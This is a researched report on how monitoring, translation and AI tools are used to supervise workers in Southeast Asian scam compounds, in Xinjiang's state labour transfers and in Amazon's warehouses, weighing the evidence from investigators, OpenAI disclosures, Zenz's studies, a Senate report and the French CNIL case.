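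SCRM Champion brings a user's accounts on 15 messaging and social media services into one window. According to the vendor, it records conversations, reports on staff performance and runs sentiment analysis, which classifies the emotional tone of text. The analysis covers replies from the people scammers contact. A manager could use it to see whether a worker is winning someone's trust, long before any money arrives.

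C4ADS infers from this that managers probably use the scores to check whether workers are meeting their quotas. This is a reasonable guess, but C4ADS published no evidence of a manager doing so. The vendor's documents list connections to OpenAI and to Dify, a platform for building applications that use AI models, but SCRM Champion's code is encrypted, so C4ADS could not tell which models handle which task.

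KT Smart Translation stores workers' chats, and a manager can have them translated into Chinese at any time. The criminal groups that run the compounds are mostly Chinese, while their workers write to people in dozens of languages. Without translation, a worker could warn a target or ask for help in a language that Chinese-speaking overseers couldn't read. C4ADS tried KT and traced its translation to four services, including Google Translate and ChatGPT.

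The vendors' ownership was hard to establish. C4ADS concluded that 007TG was probably the same business as HiSeven, a marketing company registered in Singapore. KT claimed to belong to a Singaporean company that C4ADS could not find in the country's register. CloudSeven and SCRM Champion were both listed on the online marketplace of Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese provider of computing services. 007TG closed in December 2025 and blamed hackers. C4ADS could not confirm the reason, but noted that a Telegram marketplace popular with scammers was collapsing at the same time.

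### A worker at Tai Chang

In June 2026 an investigation by the Associated Press and the PBS documentary programme *Frontline* linked the software to a particular worker. The Associated Press's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026) describes how traffickers took Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, to a compound in Myanmar. "Everyone is a robot there," Koorimannil told the reporters. He had to win over each target within four days, and on a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks.

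Records that Koorimannil smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in a month, or 1,700 a day. Nobody could hold that many conversations, so most contacts must have been very brief. The figure gives an idea of the pace managers could demand with the software.

*Incident 1588* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, draws on the agency's reporting to identify the compound as Tai Chang and the software as KT, which also monitored workers' performance. Koorimannil reported beatings for poor results and paid 500,000 rupees, about $5,300, to get out. This is the closest link on record between an AI-based product and the punishment of a trafficked worker, but it does not prove that KT's records led to the beatings. A supervisor who knew how much money each worker had brought in would not have needed those records.

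The investigation drew on tens of thousands of leaked files and interviews with 58 scam victims and about three dozen current and former scammers. It found that ChatGPT played the largest part in the software, followed by Google's Gemini. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, calculated that scammers who bought these tools had taken in tens of millions of dollars. The reporters found no evidence that the American companies had broken the law.

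OpenAI and Google replied that they had robust programmes to stop scammers. OpenAI banned three accounts after the reporters shared what they knew, which suggests that its own checks had missed them. Neither company would necessarily have known that a compound was involved, since a vendor such as KT may send them only the text to translate.

Compound operators turned to Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, when governments cut off their lines. According to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, Starlink said it had disconnected 2,500 terminals near compounds in late 2025, but at least 13 of 25 new sites in Myanmar were using the service between March and May 2026. Starlink did not answer the reporters' detailed questions.

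The reporters also examined about 200,000 connections from devices at four compounds and found that American-registered companies had carried one in five. Oracle said it was working with law enforcement on the material, and other network companies said they could not see the content they carry. These data are rougher than the evidence on the AI tools. Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* warns that they include only devices that share their location and cannot show what anyone was doing online.

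### What OpenAI saw in its own accounts

Some compounds use ChatGPT directly rather than through a vendor, so OpenAI can read what their managers type. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (October 2025) described a scam centre that was very probably in Myanmar. Its staff used ChatGPT to produce material for the fraud, and also to organise schedules, draft internal announcements, allocate desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts. Some asked about the criminal penalties for running online scams. OpenAI banned the centre's ChatGPT accounts but did not say how it had found them.

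A second case was much more directly connected to the coercion of workers. Earlier in 2026, WhatsApp gave OpenAI a lead about a network probably working in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city on the Thai border. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, reports that the users kept records of employees' debts, salary deductions, disciplinary fines and loan repayments with ChatGPT. They also used it to translate discussions about work permits, overstayed visas and rewards for recruitment, and to make advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and accommodation. Some conversations mentioned what looked like detention and attempts to escape.

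OpenAI banned these accounts too, passed information to other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the network to return. It said it could not determine the circumstances of any individual worker. It did not report that anyone had been freed as a result.

These two cases are direct evidence that managers of scam operations have used a chatbot to run a workforce. The records match several of the ILO's indicators of forced labour, including debt bondage and the withholding of wages. The evidence should be treated with caution because OpenAI chose which conversations to describe, nobody outside the company can check them, and the cases it caught may not be typical of those it missed.

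OpenAI found the Poipet network through a tip from WhatsApp's work against fraud, and the evidence about debts and detention turned up during the investigation. A farm or factory that kept the same kind of ledger of debts and fines but defrauded no one would have given WhatsApp no reason to send a tip.

### Control or paperwork

The compounds became coercive without AI. Some of the survivors in OHCHR's account had entered them as early as 2021, and the study that recorded charges for breathing the air dates from September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Confinement depends on walls, guards, seized passports and bribed officials. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, g is the harm an employer can do to a worker who leaves. In the compounds, g was already extreme, and a chatbot adds little to it.

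Much of the AI use that OpenAI saw was clerical work that a spreadsheet or a clerk could do, such as listing debts and assigning beds. OpenAI described the fraud itself in similar terms, writing in 2025 that the scam operations it had banned that year mainly used AI "as a scaling and efficiency tool". These efficiency gains are harmful because they support forced labour. A compound that holds thousands of people in debt has to know what each of them owes, and cheaper bookkeeping and translation make it easier to run a larger compound with people from more countries.

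AI may strengthen control more through monitoring than through paperwork. Scam workers sit in rows in front of supervisors, who can see if someone falls asleep but could not easily read hundreds of conversations at once before, many of them in unfamiliar languages. Stored chats, automatic translation and sentiment scores could raise the probability of detection, q, for behaviour that used to be hard to see, such as sabotage, warnings to targets or half-hearted work. This would also isolate workers further, since they could no longer communicate safely in their own language.

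AI may also change what kinds of work people can be forced to do. On Fenoaltea's account, coercion should work badly for a job such as writing persuasive messages to strangers, which seems to need a clear head. The products that C4ADS examined suggest replies, translate them and help a user keep up a role, so a frightened and exhausted person can leave much of the thinking to the software and still work quickly. If this is right, AI makes the job more like gang labour and makes it easier to coerce people to do it. It would also help to explain why recruiters now take people from many educational backgrounds. OHCHR found that one in four of the survivors in its sample had no more than secondary schooling, and an expert told the office that some survivors could not use a phone. But recruiters may instead have run short of graduates, or turned to people fleeing the war in Myanmar because they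 were easy to deceive.

There is no evidence so far that better monitoring has replaced any of the violence, though in principle it could have. The compound where Koorimannil worked used both software and batons to control workers. Compound operators can buy replacements for people they injure, so they have little reason to choose the milder method.

On present evidence, AI helps compound managers supervise and administer workers they hold by force. To show that it does more, researchers would need to find cases where a software score led to punishment, or compare compounds that use these products with compounds that do not. Leaked files might provide this evidence if they include both performance reports and records of fines. Survivors describe constant surveillance at their desks and in their dormitories, but OHCHR does not identify the technology behind it and acknowledges that understanding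 of how digital tools and trafficking interact is still limited.

### Whether automation will reduce demand for workers

If AI can write the messages, compounds might no longer need captives to send them. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs told the Associated Press that the industry may be heading for a world without human scammers, where huge numbers of AI agents work around the clock. Operators would then need no guards or dormitories, and there would be no captives who could escape and testify. Their operations would also be easier to hide than a fortified town of 10,000 people.

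Software that lets each worker handle more conversations would not necessarily reduce the number of workers in scam compounds. Suppose a compound has 1,000 workers who each handle 100 conversations at a time. If software raises that to 500, the compound needs only 200 workers to run the same 100,000 conversations. But if the operators use the lower costs to expand to 600,000 conversations, they need 1,200 workers. The number of workers then depends on how far the fraud can grow before it runs out of reachable targets, usable accounts or ways to launder the money.

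Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model supports the same conclusion, because tools that multiply what one captive can earn make coercion more profitable. This holds until the software can do nearly all the work alone and a person adds little to the takings.

Some tasks still require a person. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime reported in 2024 that criminal groups preferred human models for video calls because software for faking a face in real time was not good enough. The software has improved since then, so this may no longer be true. Bank accounts are a more lasting obstacle to full automation. Compounds force some victims to open accounts or hand over existing ones, so that stolen money can move under a real person's name.

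Recent events show no sign that demand for workers has fallen. The Poipet network, which was already using ChatGPT to write to targets, also used it to advertise for more staff. Satellite images showed at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar after a crackdown in October 2025, and OHCHR reports that operators quickly replace workers whom the authorities release. None of this measures the effect of AI, because raids move people around and nobody has counted the workforce year by year with a consistent method.

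A fall in demand for workers would be more certain to spare future recruits than to help people already in the compounds. Operators also make money from workers by selling them to other compounds or demanding ransoms, which have reached $100,000. They have tortured people during video calls to make their families pay. Operators could still profit in these ways from workers whom AI had made useless for fraud.

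## State labour transfers in Xinjiang

In Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, officials move rural people out of farming and into factories, building sites and seasonal harvest work under a state programme called Poverty Alleviation through Labour Transfer. They focus on Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. These workers are not prisoners, and some earn more than they did on the land. Whether this is forced labour depends on what happens to people who refuse a job or leave one.

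Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from Adrian Zenz, a researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in Washington, who works mainly from Chinese government documents. In *Forced Labor in Xinjiang and Central Asia*, Zenz distinguishes the transfers from the work placements attached to Xinjiang's internment camps. The authorities detained between one and two million people in the camps from 2017, and sent some of them to factories from 2018. These placements probably stopped at the end of 2019. The transfers, which take people who are not in detention, began in the early 2000s and expanded again from 2021.

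### From the village register to the factory

Officials first survey villages for "surplus" labourers, meaning subsistence farmers whose work a modernised farm would not need. In 2019 the region counted 2.59 million of them, including 1.65 million in the four southern prefectures where Uyghurs are the majority. Governments across China have moved such workers into industry for decades, and Zenz (2023), in *The conceptual evolution of poverty alleviation through labour transfer*, accepts that the policy was legitimate in itself before it became coercive in Xinjiang. There was some compulsion as early as 2007, when a township leader near Kashgar said that some farmers went voluntarily but that nobody could carry out the policy "without any force".

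From 2014 the central government treated rural unemployment in Xinjiang as a security problem. Xi Jinping said in an internal speech that people without jobs would "provoke trouble" and that working in companies would encourage minorities to mix with others and study Chinese culture. The region then planned 2.2 million labour transfers a year for 2016 to 2020 and averaged 2.87 million. *Forced Labor in the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region* (Zenz, 2024) reports that counties have their own quotas, such as 82,000 for Yutian in 2023. An internal village document describes an order to round up "all women and other surplus laborers", 500 people from 391 households, for work in nearby cities.

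Teams of officials posted to the villages go from house to house to fill these quotas. They do what the documents call "thought work" until farmers change their minds about taking a job. People then receive training that can include Chinese lessons, political instruction and military drill. In a practice called order-oriented training, companies tell the state how many workers they need, and the state trains and delivers them.

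The authorities also remove reasons to stay at home. In one township in Zhaosu County, farmers had signed over the rights to 90% of the farmland by 2023, mostly to large growers. Officials then transferred more than 500 workers from one village. In 2020 the state said it had put transferred workers' children in institutional care and elderly relatives in care homes, and had taken over managing the workers' farms and livestock. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, this lowers u, the value of a worker's alternatives, even without a threat.

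In the first ten months of 2018, only 13% of transfers went outside the worker's own prefecture and about 1% went to other provinces. The long-distance transfers are easier to study from outside because workers post videos of them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* traced Xinjiang workers to 75 factories in 11 other regions of China, as described in Pulitzer Center's *China's Economy Runs on Uyghur Forced Labor* (2025). When 30 or more workers travel together, government minders and security guards go with them. The minders stay on, and the workers live in dormitories. One man from Kashgar had to tell his minder every time he left the factory, though the minder relaxed this rule as he came to trust him. The man worked 12 to 14 hours a day and thought the pay was decent.

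### Refusing a transfer

The main documentary evidence that people are punished for refusing transfers is a classified directive from Kashgar, issued in February 2017, just before the mass internments. It lists 21 kinds of people to detain, including those who refuse welfare policies "without reason" or do not take part in activities that local organisations arrange. Zenz interprets these entries as covering labour transfers and calls the evidence conclusive. That interpretation is plausible, but the entries do not mention the transfers, and the one entry about refusing jobs concerns offers from agencies that resettle former prisoners.

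A Uyghur woman whom Zenz calls Gulzia spent about a year and a half in a camp and said that two of her cellmates were there because they had refused factory jobs. One of the cellmates had two small children and helped her husband's parents on their farm. This is second-hand testimony from one camp, and Zenz acknowledged in 2023 that there were no known first-hand accounts of recent transfers.

In April 2026 a former police officer, Zhang Yabo, described how officials punished villagers who refused transfers. Zhang, a member of China's Han ethnic majority, served in the Hotan area from 2014 to 2023, mostly as a village officer. Adrian Zenz interviewed him for *Xinjiang's Repression of Uyghurs Has Evolved, Not Ended*, an article in *Foreign Policy*. According to Zhang, villagers who turned down a transfer first faced extra Chinese classes, unpaid communal work and repeated home visits. Officials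 also summoned them to daily meetings that could last until two or three in the morning. Those who kept refusing were sent to short-term detention, where guards deliberately made them suffer. In early 2023 local authorities received quotas for such detentions, which lasted up to 15 days. To fill the quotas, officials looked for people who had disobeyed in the previous ten years, including people who had once declined a transfer.

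Zhang also supervised Uyghurs sent to pick cotton between 2018 and 2020. The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *Unprecedented Whistleblower Testimony from Inside China's Police Apparatus* (2026) reports that the authorities confiscated the pickers' identity cards to stop them from escaping. Taking workers' identity documents is one of the ILO's eleven indicators of forced labour.

Zhang's testimony alone cannot confirm "beyond doubt" that forced labour has continued, though the foundation says it does. He worked in one part of Xinjiang and left the police in late 2023, so his account cannot cover the whole region or the years since. The documents he gave Zenz verify his service but not every event he describes. A defector may also have reasons to tell a host country what it expects to hear. But Zhang admits his own part in the abuses, and the penalties he describes fit the earlier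 directive and Gulzia's account.

### The early-warning system

Xinjiang's plan for 2021 to 2025 puts more weight on keeping people in work than earlier plans did. Its main tool is the Unemployment Monitoring and Early Warning system, which an anti-poverty plan first ordered in 2017. *Unemployment Monitoring and Early Warning* (Zenz, 2022) uses planning documents and state media to piece together how the system operates.

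The system holds data on the income and employment of rural households. In 2021 the region sent 400,000 officials to collect this information from 12 million rural households, according to the state newspaper *China Daily*, though the figure probably counts people, since Xinjiang has only about 26 million inhabitants. The officials selected 774,000 households, or perhaps people, for "real-time monitoring". The government wants to repeat the full check every quarter. The Pulitzer Center reports that the government has also told local authorities to digitise the personnel files of all transferred workers, and that these files feed into the same system. A database called the Poverty Alleviation Big Data Platform analyses the data.

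State media describe a four-colour code that every level of government uses to warn of falling household incomes. Officials must step in when a household's income is about to fall below the poverty line. Karakax County's plan also calls for monitoring any household whose income drops suddenly. Zenz does not give the thresholds for the four colours.

Once a household is flagged, the county and township governments have to find out why its income fell. Their first remedy is a labour transfer. People who lack the skills for a transfer may get a public welfare job, a post the state creates locally. Only people who are unable to work can receive benefits instead. State media presented one such case as a success. Officials moved a construction worker with high blood pressure to a garment factory, and his wife, who had kidney disease, later started work as a cleaner. Zenz suspects that one wage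 would have left their household of seven below the poverty line.

The system makes it hard to leave a job because resigning shows up as lost income. As an invented example, suppose the system flags households with an income below 500 yuan a month per person. If two members of a family of seven each earn 2,000 yuan a month, the household has about 571 yuan per person. When one of them goes home to farm and look after a parent, recorded income falls to about 286 yuan per person and the system flags the household, even if the family is content with the change and grows much of its own food. Officials then visit and offer another transfer. Refusing it carries the risks that Zhang and Gulzia described.

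A second rule affects families who are not poor. The previous plan required one person in each household to have a job, while the current plan requires everybody who is able to work to have a job. Officials can therefore treat a woman who stays at home to raise children as a problem even if her husband earns enough for the family.

The same software would do much less harm if people could say no. Other parts of China run similar monitoring, though Zenz notes that it is usually less intense and coercive. An alert that a family's breadwinner has fallen ill is useful to a welfare office that can send money. But a village official in Xinjiang told *China Daily* that support payments would create a "welfare trap".

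Of 51,154 workers transferred from southern Xinjiang, only 61 left, or about one in 840, according to an official account from 2020. Agencies in the workers' home and work regions monitored them closely and aimed to keep 95% in their jobs. Officials had reason to report a good result, so the true number may be higher. If the figure is even roughly right, it is hard to explain by good pay alone, since people in ordinary factory jobs also leave because of illness, family or boredom. Because the account dates from 2020, it cannot show what the newer monitoring has added.

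### The police platform

The police use a different system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), to flag people as security risks. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a study for C4ADS, reports that the platform combines data from checkpoints, biometric records and devices that detect nearby phones. One possible trigger for a flag is that a person "looks Uyghur". People the system rates as high risk may face interrogation, detention or coerced labour.

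The early-warning system flags falling incomes, and the police platform flags supposed threats. No published evidence shows that the two exchange data automatically, but the same people work with both. Zenz found that the officials, village teams and neighbourhood surveillance network that check on incomes also helped to choose people for internment. An internal directive on the internments told officials to examine people's "occupation and living conditions" when deciding who was untrustworthy, so people without stable or state-approved work ran a higher risk of internment.

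The income visits are coercive because the official who asks why a family earns less belongs to a local administration that can also have someone detained, and the family knows it. In the inequality q × P ≥ e, the early-warning system raises q, the chance that officials notice someone has stopped working, and the police and detention centres provide the penalty P.

The Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *Response to the U.S. Department of State's Notice of Request for Information* (2026) says that the police platform also monitors transferred workers. For this it cites studies of the platform and the camps from 2019 and 2021, so it is weak evidence about how the police treat transferred workers today.

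### Face recognition at a vocational school

The most detailed recent evidence of AI is a "smart campus" contract for Yanqi Vocational Technical School, which Kondi found by searching about 420,000 government and paramilitary projects in Xinjiang for mentions of data centres. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state paramilitary organisation that also runs farms, companies and whole cities, operates the school. The Corps agreed the contract in October 2024 for 796,900 yuan (about $113,000), with completion due by March 2025.

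The contract calls for 15 face-recognition terminals from the Chinese manufacturer Hikvision, five at the canteen and ten at building entrances. Each terminal can store 50,000 faces, identify one in under 0.2 seconds, and tell a live face from a photograph. The system logs each student's meals and movements. If a student breaks the curfew or enters a building without permission, it sends staff an alert with a photo and the student's details.

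Face recognition is AI because it uses a model that has learned to match images, but the curfew alert needs only a fixed rule, such as a time after which nobody may come in. The contract allows ordinary graphics cards from the American companies Nvidia or AMD, which fall below the performance limits in US export controls.

Kondi writes as if the school already tracks its students in this way, but according to a note in the same study, no public source confirms the project's status. The contract is therefore good evidence of what the school ordered but weaker evidence of what it uses. Kondi warns against generalising from this case.

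The students are not transferred workers, and Kondi does not follow any of them into a job. Other vocational schools do supply workers to the transfer programme. In September 2022, officials at a school in Artush pinned red fabric flowers on dozens of people and put them on coaches to a circuit-board factory more than 2,000 miles away. A dormitory system that reports every late return would suit a factory that houses transferred workers, but the Yanqi contract does not show that any factory has one.

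### How much of this is AI

| Part of the system | What it does | Technology in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and personnel files | List who can work and where officials have sent them | Databases |
| Early-warning system | Flags households whose income falls | Database with thresholds, plus unspecified "big data analysis" |
| Village teams | Check incomes and press people to accept jobs | Home visits |
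| Police platform | Flags people as security risks | Biometric and other sensors, and a data platform whose scoring method Kondi does not describe |
| Yanqi school contract | Records movements and reports curfew breaches | Face recognition, which is AI, with fixed rules for alerts |

On this evidence, the programme that assigns people to jobs relies mostly on databases and officials. "Big data analysis" may involve a machine-learning model that predicts which families will fall into poverty, but it could also mean comparing a family's income with the poverty line. Zhang mentions no software in the published account of how officials broke down resistance.

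The system also needs many officials. If the 12 million figure counts people, the 2021 campaign used one official for every 30. Once the campaign had cut the list to 774,000 cases, there were about two cases per official. The software probably helps most by shortening the list, which tells officials whom to watch between the big surveys. AI might shorten the list further or predict which workers will resign, but no source describes this.

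### China's position and the limits of the evidence

China denies that any of this is forced labour and presents the transfers as poverty relief. Its foreign ministry said in 2021 that Xinjiang had "only voluntary employment and free choice in the labor market", and its embassy in Washington told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that allegations of forced labour were "vicious lies". China ratified the ILO's two forced labour conventions in 2022.

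The labour transfer programme raises some people's incomes, and some workers may have wanted to go. One told reporters that he had taken a factory job because his mother and grandmother needed hospital care. But workers can be decently paid and still be coerced, and official documents describe people who had to be persuaded repeatedly. When Chinese scholars surveyed a village near Kashgar for a 2016 study, 85% of respondents did not support the state's drive to send people to work elsewhere.

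In January 2026 a group of UN human rights experts disagreed with China. Their statement, published in OHCHR's *UN experts alarmed by reports of forced labour* (2026), describes a "persistent pattern of alleged State-imposed forced labour" affecting Uyghurs, Kazakhs, Kyrgyz and Tibetans. They said that workers reportedly could not refuse or change jobs for fear of punishment, and that the worst cases might amount to enslavement as a crime against humanity. The UN Human Rights Council appoints these experts, but they are unpaid and independent of UN staff, as the International Campaign for Tibet's *UN experts sound the alarm* (2026) explains. They based their statement on reports and asked for access to investigate. The ILO's committee of experts was more cautious that year, and asked China to ensure that transfers take place without the menace of a penalty.

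Official figures put the number of transfers in 2025 at 3.4 million, the highest on record. The five-year plan had projected 13.75 million for 2021 to 2025, or 2.75 million a year. One person can be transferred more than once in a year, so the 2025 total covers somewhat more than three million people. The statistics include Han workers and people who found jobs for themselves, so the total is not a count of forced labourers. Zenz estimated in 2022 that up to two million people were at risk of coercion through transfers. This is a judgement about who is exposed to pressure, and nobody has been able to survey them.

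Most of the evidence comes from the state's own documents. These are persuasive on some points, since officials had no reason to invent orders to round up villagers, but less reliable on results, which local governments may exaggerate because they must meet quotas. A harsh rule in one county may not apply elsewhere. The UN human rights office and other researchers cited a plan from Qapqal County that deducted points from people who refused training or transfers, but Zenz found no similar rule in other areas.

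Zenz has also criticised other researchers for using evidence about the camps to show that the transfers are coercive. Camp workers sometimes earned almost nothing, while transferred workers can earn more than they did from farming. Zenz's own work needs similar care, because the foundation campaigns on the issue and many others rely on the work's findings. The UN human rights office adopted Zenz's division between the two labour systems in 2022, and the Coalition's submission cites several of the studies, so when these organisations agree, they are partly repeating the same research. The factory videos and interviews that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and its partners collected are more independent, but they mostly concern workers sent to other provinces, who are a small minority of those transferred.

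Journalists, labour inspectors and UN investigators cannot move freely in Xinjiang, and workers there cannot safely criticise the programme. Independent checks would help importers, who must show under the US Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act that goods from the region are free of forced labour. Since 2021 state media have also published fewer of the boastful local stories researchers relied on. According to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief*, a regulation on state secrets in Xinjiang that took effect in March 2026 requires the use of AI and big data to monitor information flows, and new rules in April allow China to penalise foreign companies that cut their reliance on Chinese suppliers. Researchers know about the early-warning system from its rules, official totals and stories in state media. They have not had access to the software, and cannot freely interview people whose drop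 in income set off an alert.

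## Quotas and tracking in Amazon's warehouses

Amazon is the second-largest private employer in the United States, where more than 740,000 people work in its warehouses. The company tracks many of them scan by scan and disciplines those who fall behind its targets. They can resign, so working to these targets is not in itself forced labour. In Saudi Arabia, however, Amnesty International interviewed migrants who had paid heavily for jobs in Amazon's warehouses, worked to targets there, and struggled to leave.

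### From a scan to a warning

Most jobs on the warehouse floor involve stowing items on shelves, picking them for orders, or packing them. A worker logs in by scanning the barcode on a badge, then scans each item and the shelf or container it belongs in. Each scan records who handled what, where and when. The software turns these records into a few simple measures, which the Senate HELP Committee's *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) describes.

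| Measure | How the software calculates it |
|---|---|
| Rate | Items a worker processes per hour |
| Takt time | Average number of seconds between one scan and the next |
| Time off task, or idle time | Periods of inactivity for which the system has no valid reason |

Majority staff working for the committee's chairman, Senator Bernie Sanders, interviewed 135 current and former workers. Those in warehouses with robots said they were expected to stow up to 350 items an hour or pick up to 450. On a machine that seals small envelopes, the expected rate was 600 an hour, or one every six seconds.

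Takt time is the average time between a worker's scans, and it includes pauses. One worker had to average no more than 13 seconds over the whole shift, or about 277 items an hour, including time lost to toilet trips and machine faults. If he spent five minutes of an hour away from his station, he had to scan the same 277 items in 55 minutes, or one every 11.9 seconds.

When workers fall behind, automated systems start a disciplinary process that can end in dismissal, according to the committee. Workers interviewed for *Fulfillment of the Work Games* said that a gap of a few minutes could bring a manager over to ask for an explanation, and one said that more than two hours off task meant instant dismissal. The interviews took place between 2020 and 2022, so these limits may have changed.

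Amazon's first step was gentler in its French warehouses. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on a case discussed below, explains that Amazon sent an "awareness letter" to anyone who built up too much idle time or whose performance fell by more than 10% from one week to the next. A packer who went from 250 items an hour to 220, a 12% drop, would have received one. The letter invited the worker to discuss retraining, but disciplinary sanctions sometimes followed.

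None of this needs AI, because a clock, a counter and a few thresholds are enough to calculate a rate, spot a gap and issue a warning. Amazon does use more complex algorithms in its warehouses, for example to direct workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, where lifting strains the body less.

### What a manager can change

Tracking records are often wrong. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* reports workers' accounts of scanners logging them out without warning and stopped conveyor belts lowering their figures. Some jobs, such as restocking packing stations or training new staff, produce no scans, so the software records the worker as idle unless someone enters a code for the work by hand.

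Managers can correct such errors. If a worker explains a gap convincingly, the manager can clear it from the record. Otherwise the manager may give a verbal warning and can escalate it. Several workers said that being on good terms with managers helped. One said she was lucky that her manager believed her when the system logged an hour of work as a break.

In the earlier inequality for coercion, f is the chance that the software wrongly flags someone who complied. A manager who listens to workers lowers f, but mainly for those the manager already trusts, so a new or unpopular worker is more likely to be punished for the same machine fault.

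Managers can also falsify the record. One worker described managers who changed how an employee's activity log classified time, hiding hours that would have made their own department look unproductive.

Workers manipulate the figures too. Some log out for five minutes so that the system gives an awkward route to someone else. Others print the barcodes for a list of items and scan them all in one place, without walking to the shelves. One stower scans a book and its shelf ten times in a row, then puts all ten copies away together, so each seems to take very little time. These tricks give workers some relief, but mostly by producing the high numbers management wants. The study treats them partly as a form of consent.

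### Does Amazon have quotas?

Amazon has repeatedly denied having quotas. It called the idea "a misconception" in 2022, and in June 2024 it said that it had no "fixed quotas". The Senate committee called these denials false. Its staff toured a Maryland warehouse and saw a whiteboard listing the expected rates for different jobs, and a worker gave them a photograph of a similar board elsewhere.

In its reply to the report, Amazon wrote that it does have performance expectations, which it bases on what the team at each site is achieving that week and adjusts for factors such as the season. It said that it asks only for what the "vast majority" of the team has shown to be possible, and that few people fall short. By this account, no single number applies at every site or stays the same for months.

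An expectation of this kind is still a quota in the sense used here, because a worker who misses it risks a penalty. It may even be harder to meet than a fixed number. Suppose a site expects the rate that nine in ten of its workers reach, which is 220 items an hour. If everyone speeds up by 5% to avoid a penalty, that rate rises to 231 and one in ten still falls short, so the extra work hasn't reduced anyone's risk. Tricks such as scanning printed barcodes would also raise the expected rate, so workers who follow instructions would have to compete with rates that nobody really achieved.

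Amazon has not published its formula, so this example shows only how a target based on co-workers' results can rise. Workers described something similar. One told the committee that people who reached their expected rate were pressured to beat their own best number, with no bonus for doing so. Another said that reaching 99.6% of the rate counted as underperformance unless the manager accepted an excuse.

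### The French decision

France's data protection authority, CNIL, inspected two of Amazon's warehouses in 2019. Amazon then had about 6,200 permanent warehouse workers in the country and used 21,000 temporary ones. In December 2023 CNIL fined the company's French logistics arm €32 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) names three indicators that it considered illegal:

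- "Stow Machine Gun" reports an error when someone stowing goods scans an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one.
- "Idle time" reports that a scanner has been inactive for ten minutes or more.
- "Latency under ten minutes" reports interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

The first of these flags people for working too fast, since Amazon treats very quick scans as a sign of mistakes. It could plausibly flag the stower who scans ten books in a row. CNIL accepted that Amazon needed scanners to run its warehouses, but thought the company was tracking people's movements to the nearest second and could make them justify any pause. It also objected that Amazon kept every worker's detailed data for 31 days, when live data and weekly totals would have been enough to help, train and assess staff.

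Amazon called its warehouse systems "industry standard", according to Insurance Journal's *French Regulator Fines Amazon for 'Intrusive' Staff Surveillance* (2024). It appealed the fine to the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, which ruled on 23 December 2025. *Flash 1/2026* (2026), ACA-Europe's bulletin on European court decisions, reports that the court found the indicators lawful because they did not go beyond what Amazon's legitimate interests required or intrude excessively on workers' privacy, health and safety. The court agreed that keeping all the indicators for 31 days was unlawful, and cut the fine to €15 million.

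PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court based its reasoning on how narrowly each indicator operates. The signal for fast scans sets no minimum speed. The idle-time alert covers only pauses of at least ten minutes, and the latency indicator applies only just before and after scheduled breaks. CNIL had described constant monitoring of even very short interruptions, so it and the court disagreed partly about how much of the day the software monitored.

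While the case was under way, Amazon said it would switch off the signal for fast scans and raise the idle-time alert from ten minutes to 30, SecurityWeek reported. It also promised to keep the data for only seven days. Of these changes, only the shorter storage period addresses a breach that the court upheld. French warehouses may therefore monitor workers closely in real time, but Amazon has to justify how long it keeps the data. This makes it harder for a manager to search through a month of small pauses for a reason to discipline someone, but it does little to reduce pressure during the shift.

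### Pace and injuries

The Senate committee calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the warehousing average in 2023. It also found that in each of the previous seven years Amazon's workers were nearly twice as likely to be injured as workers in other companies' warehouses. The first gap is smaller because the warehousing average includes Amazon's injuries, which raise it.

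Amazon disputes the comparison. It compares its large warehouses with employers that have more than 1,000 staff, because those warehouses average 1,400. It compares its smaller sites with courier companies, and reports 6.3 injuries at those sites in 2023 against an industry average of 9.7. Such rates are usually counted per 100 full-time workers a year. By Amazon's figures, its overall rate of recordable injuries in the US fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and the rate of injuries that made workers miss at least a day of work fell by 75%.

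The company also argues that injuries should have risen as deliveries became faster if speed caused them. Yet it attributes the faster deliveries to keeping goods closer to customers and cutting steps from the journey, not to people working faster. If so, delivery times are a poor measure of how hard a picker works, and the comparison cannot show whether a faster pace hurts people.

*Pain Points* (2023), a survey by Beth Gutelius and Sanjay Pinto at the University of Illinois Chicago, covered 1,484 workers at 451 Amazon sites in 42 states. About 41% said they had been injured on the job, and 69% said they had taken unpaid time off in the previous month because of pain or exhaustion from work. These percentages may be too high for the whole workforce, because the researchers recruited through social media and people in pain may have been more likely to answer. The sample is still much broader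 than the committee's interviews, which relied on workers who came forward.

The most direct evidence on pace and injuries comes from Amazon's own research. During the pandemic, the company temporarily stopped disciplining workers for low speed and gave them more time off. In 2020 it set up a team, Project Soteria, which found that both policies were associated with a lower risk of injury and asked Amazon to make them permanent. Senior leaders refused, citing concern about productivity and on-time delivery. Two years later the team again linked speed to injuries and proposed a slower pace in the jobs it had studied, but Amazon rejected that proposal too.

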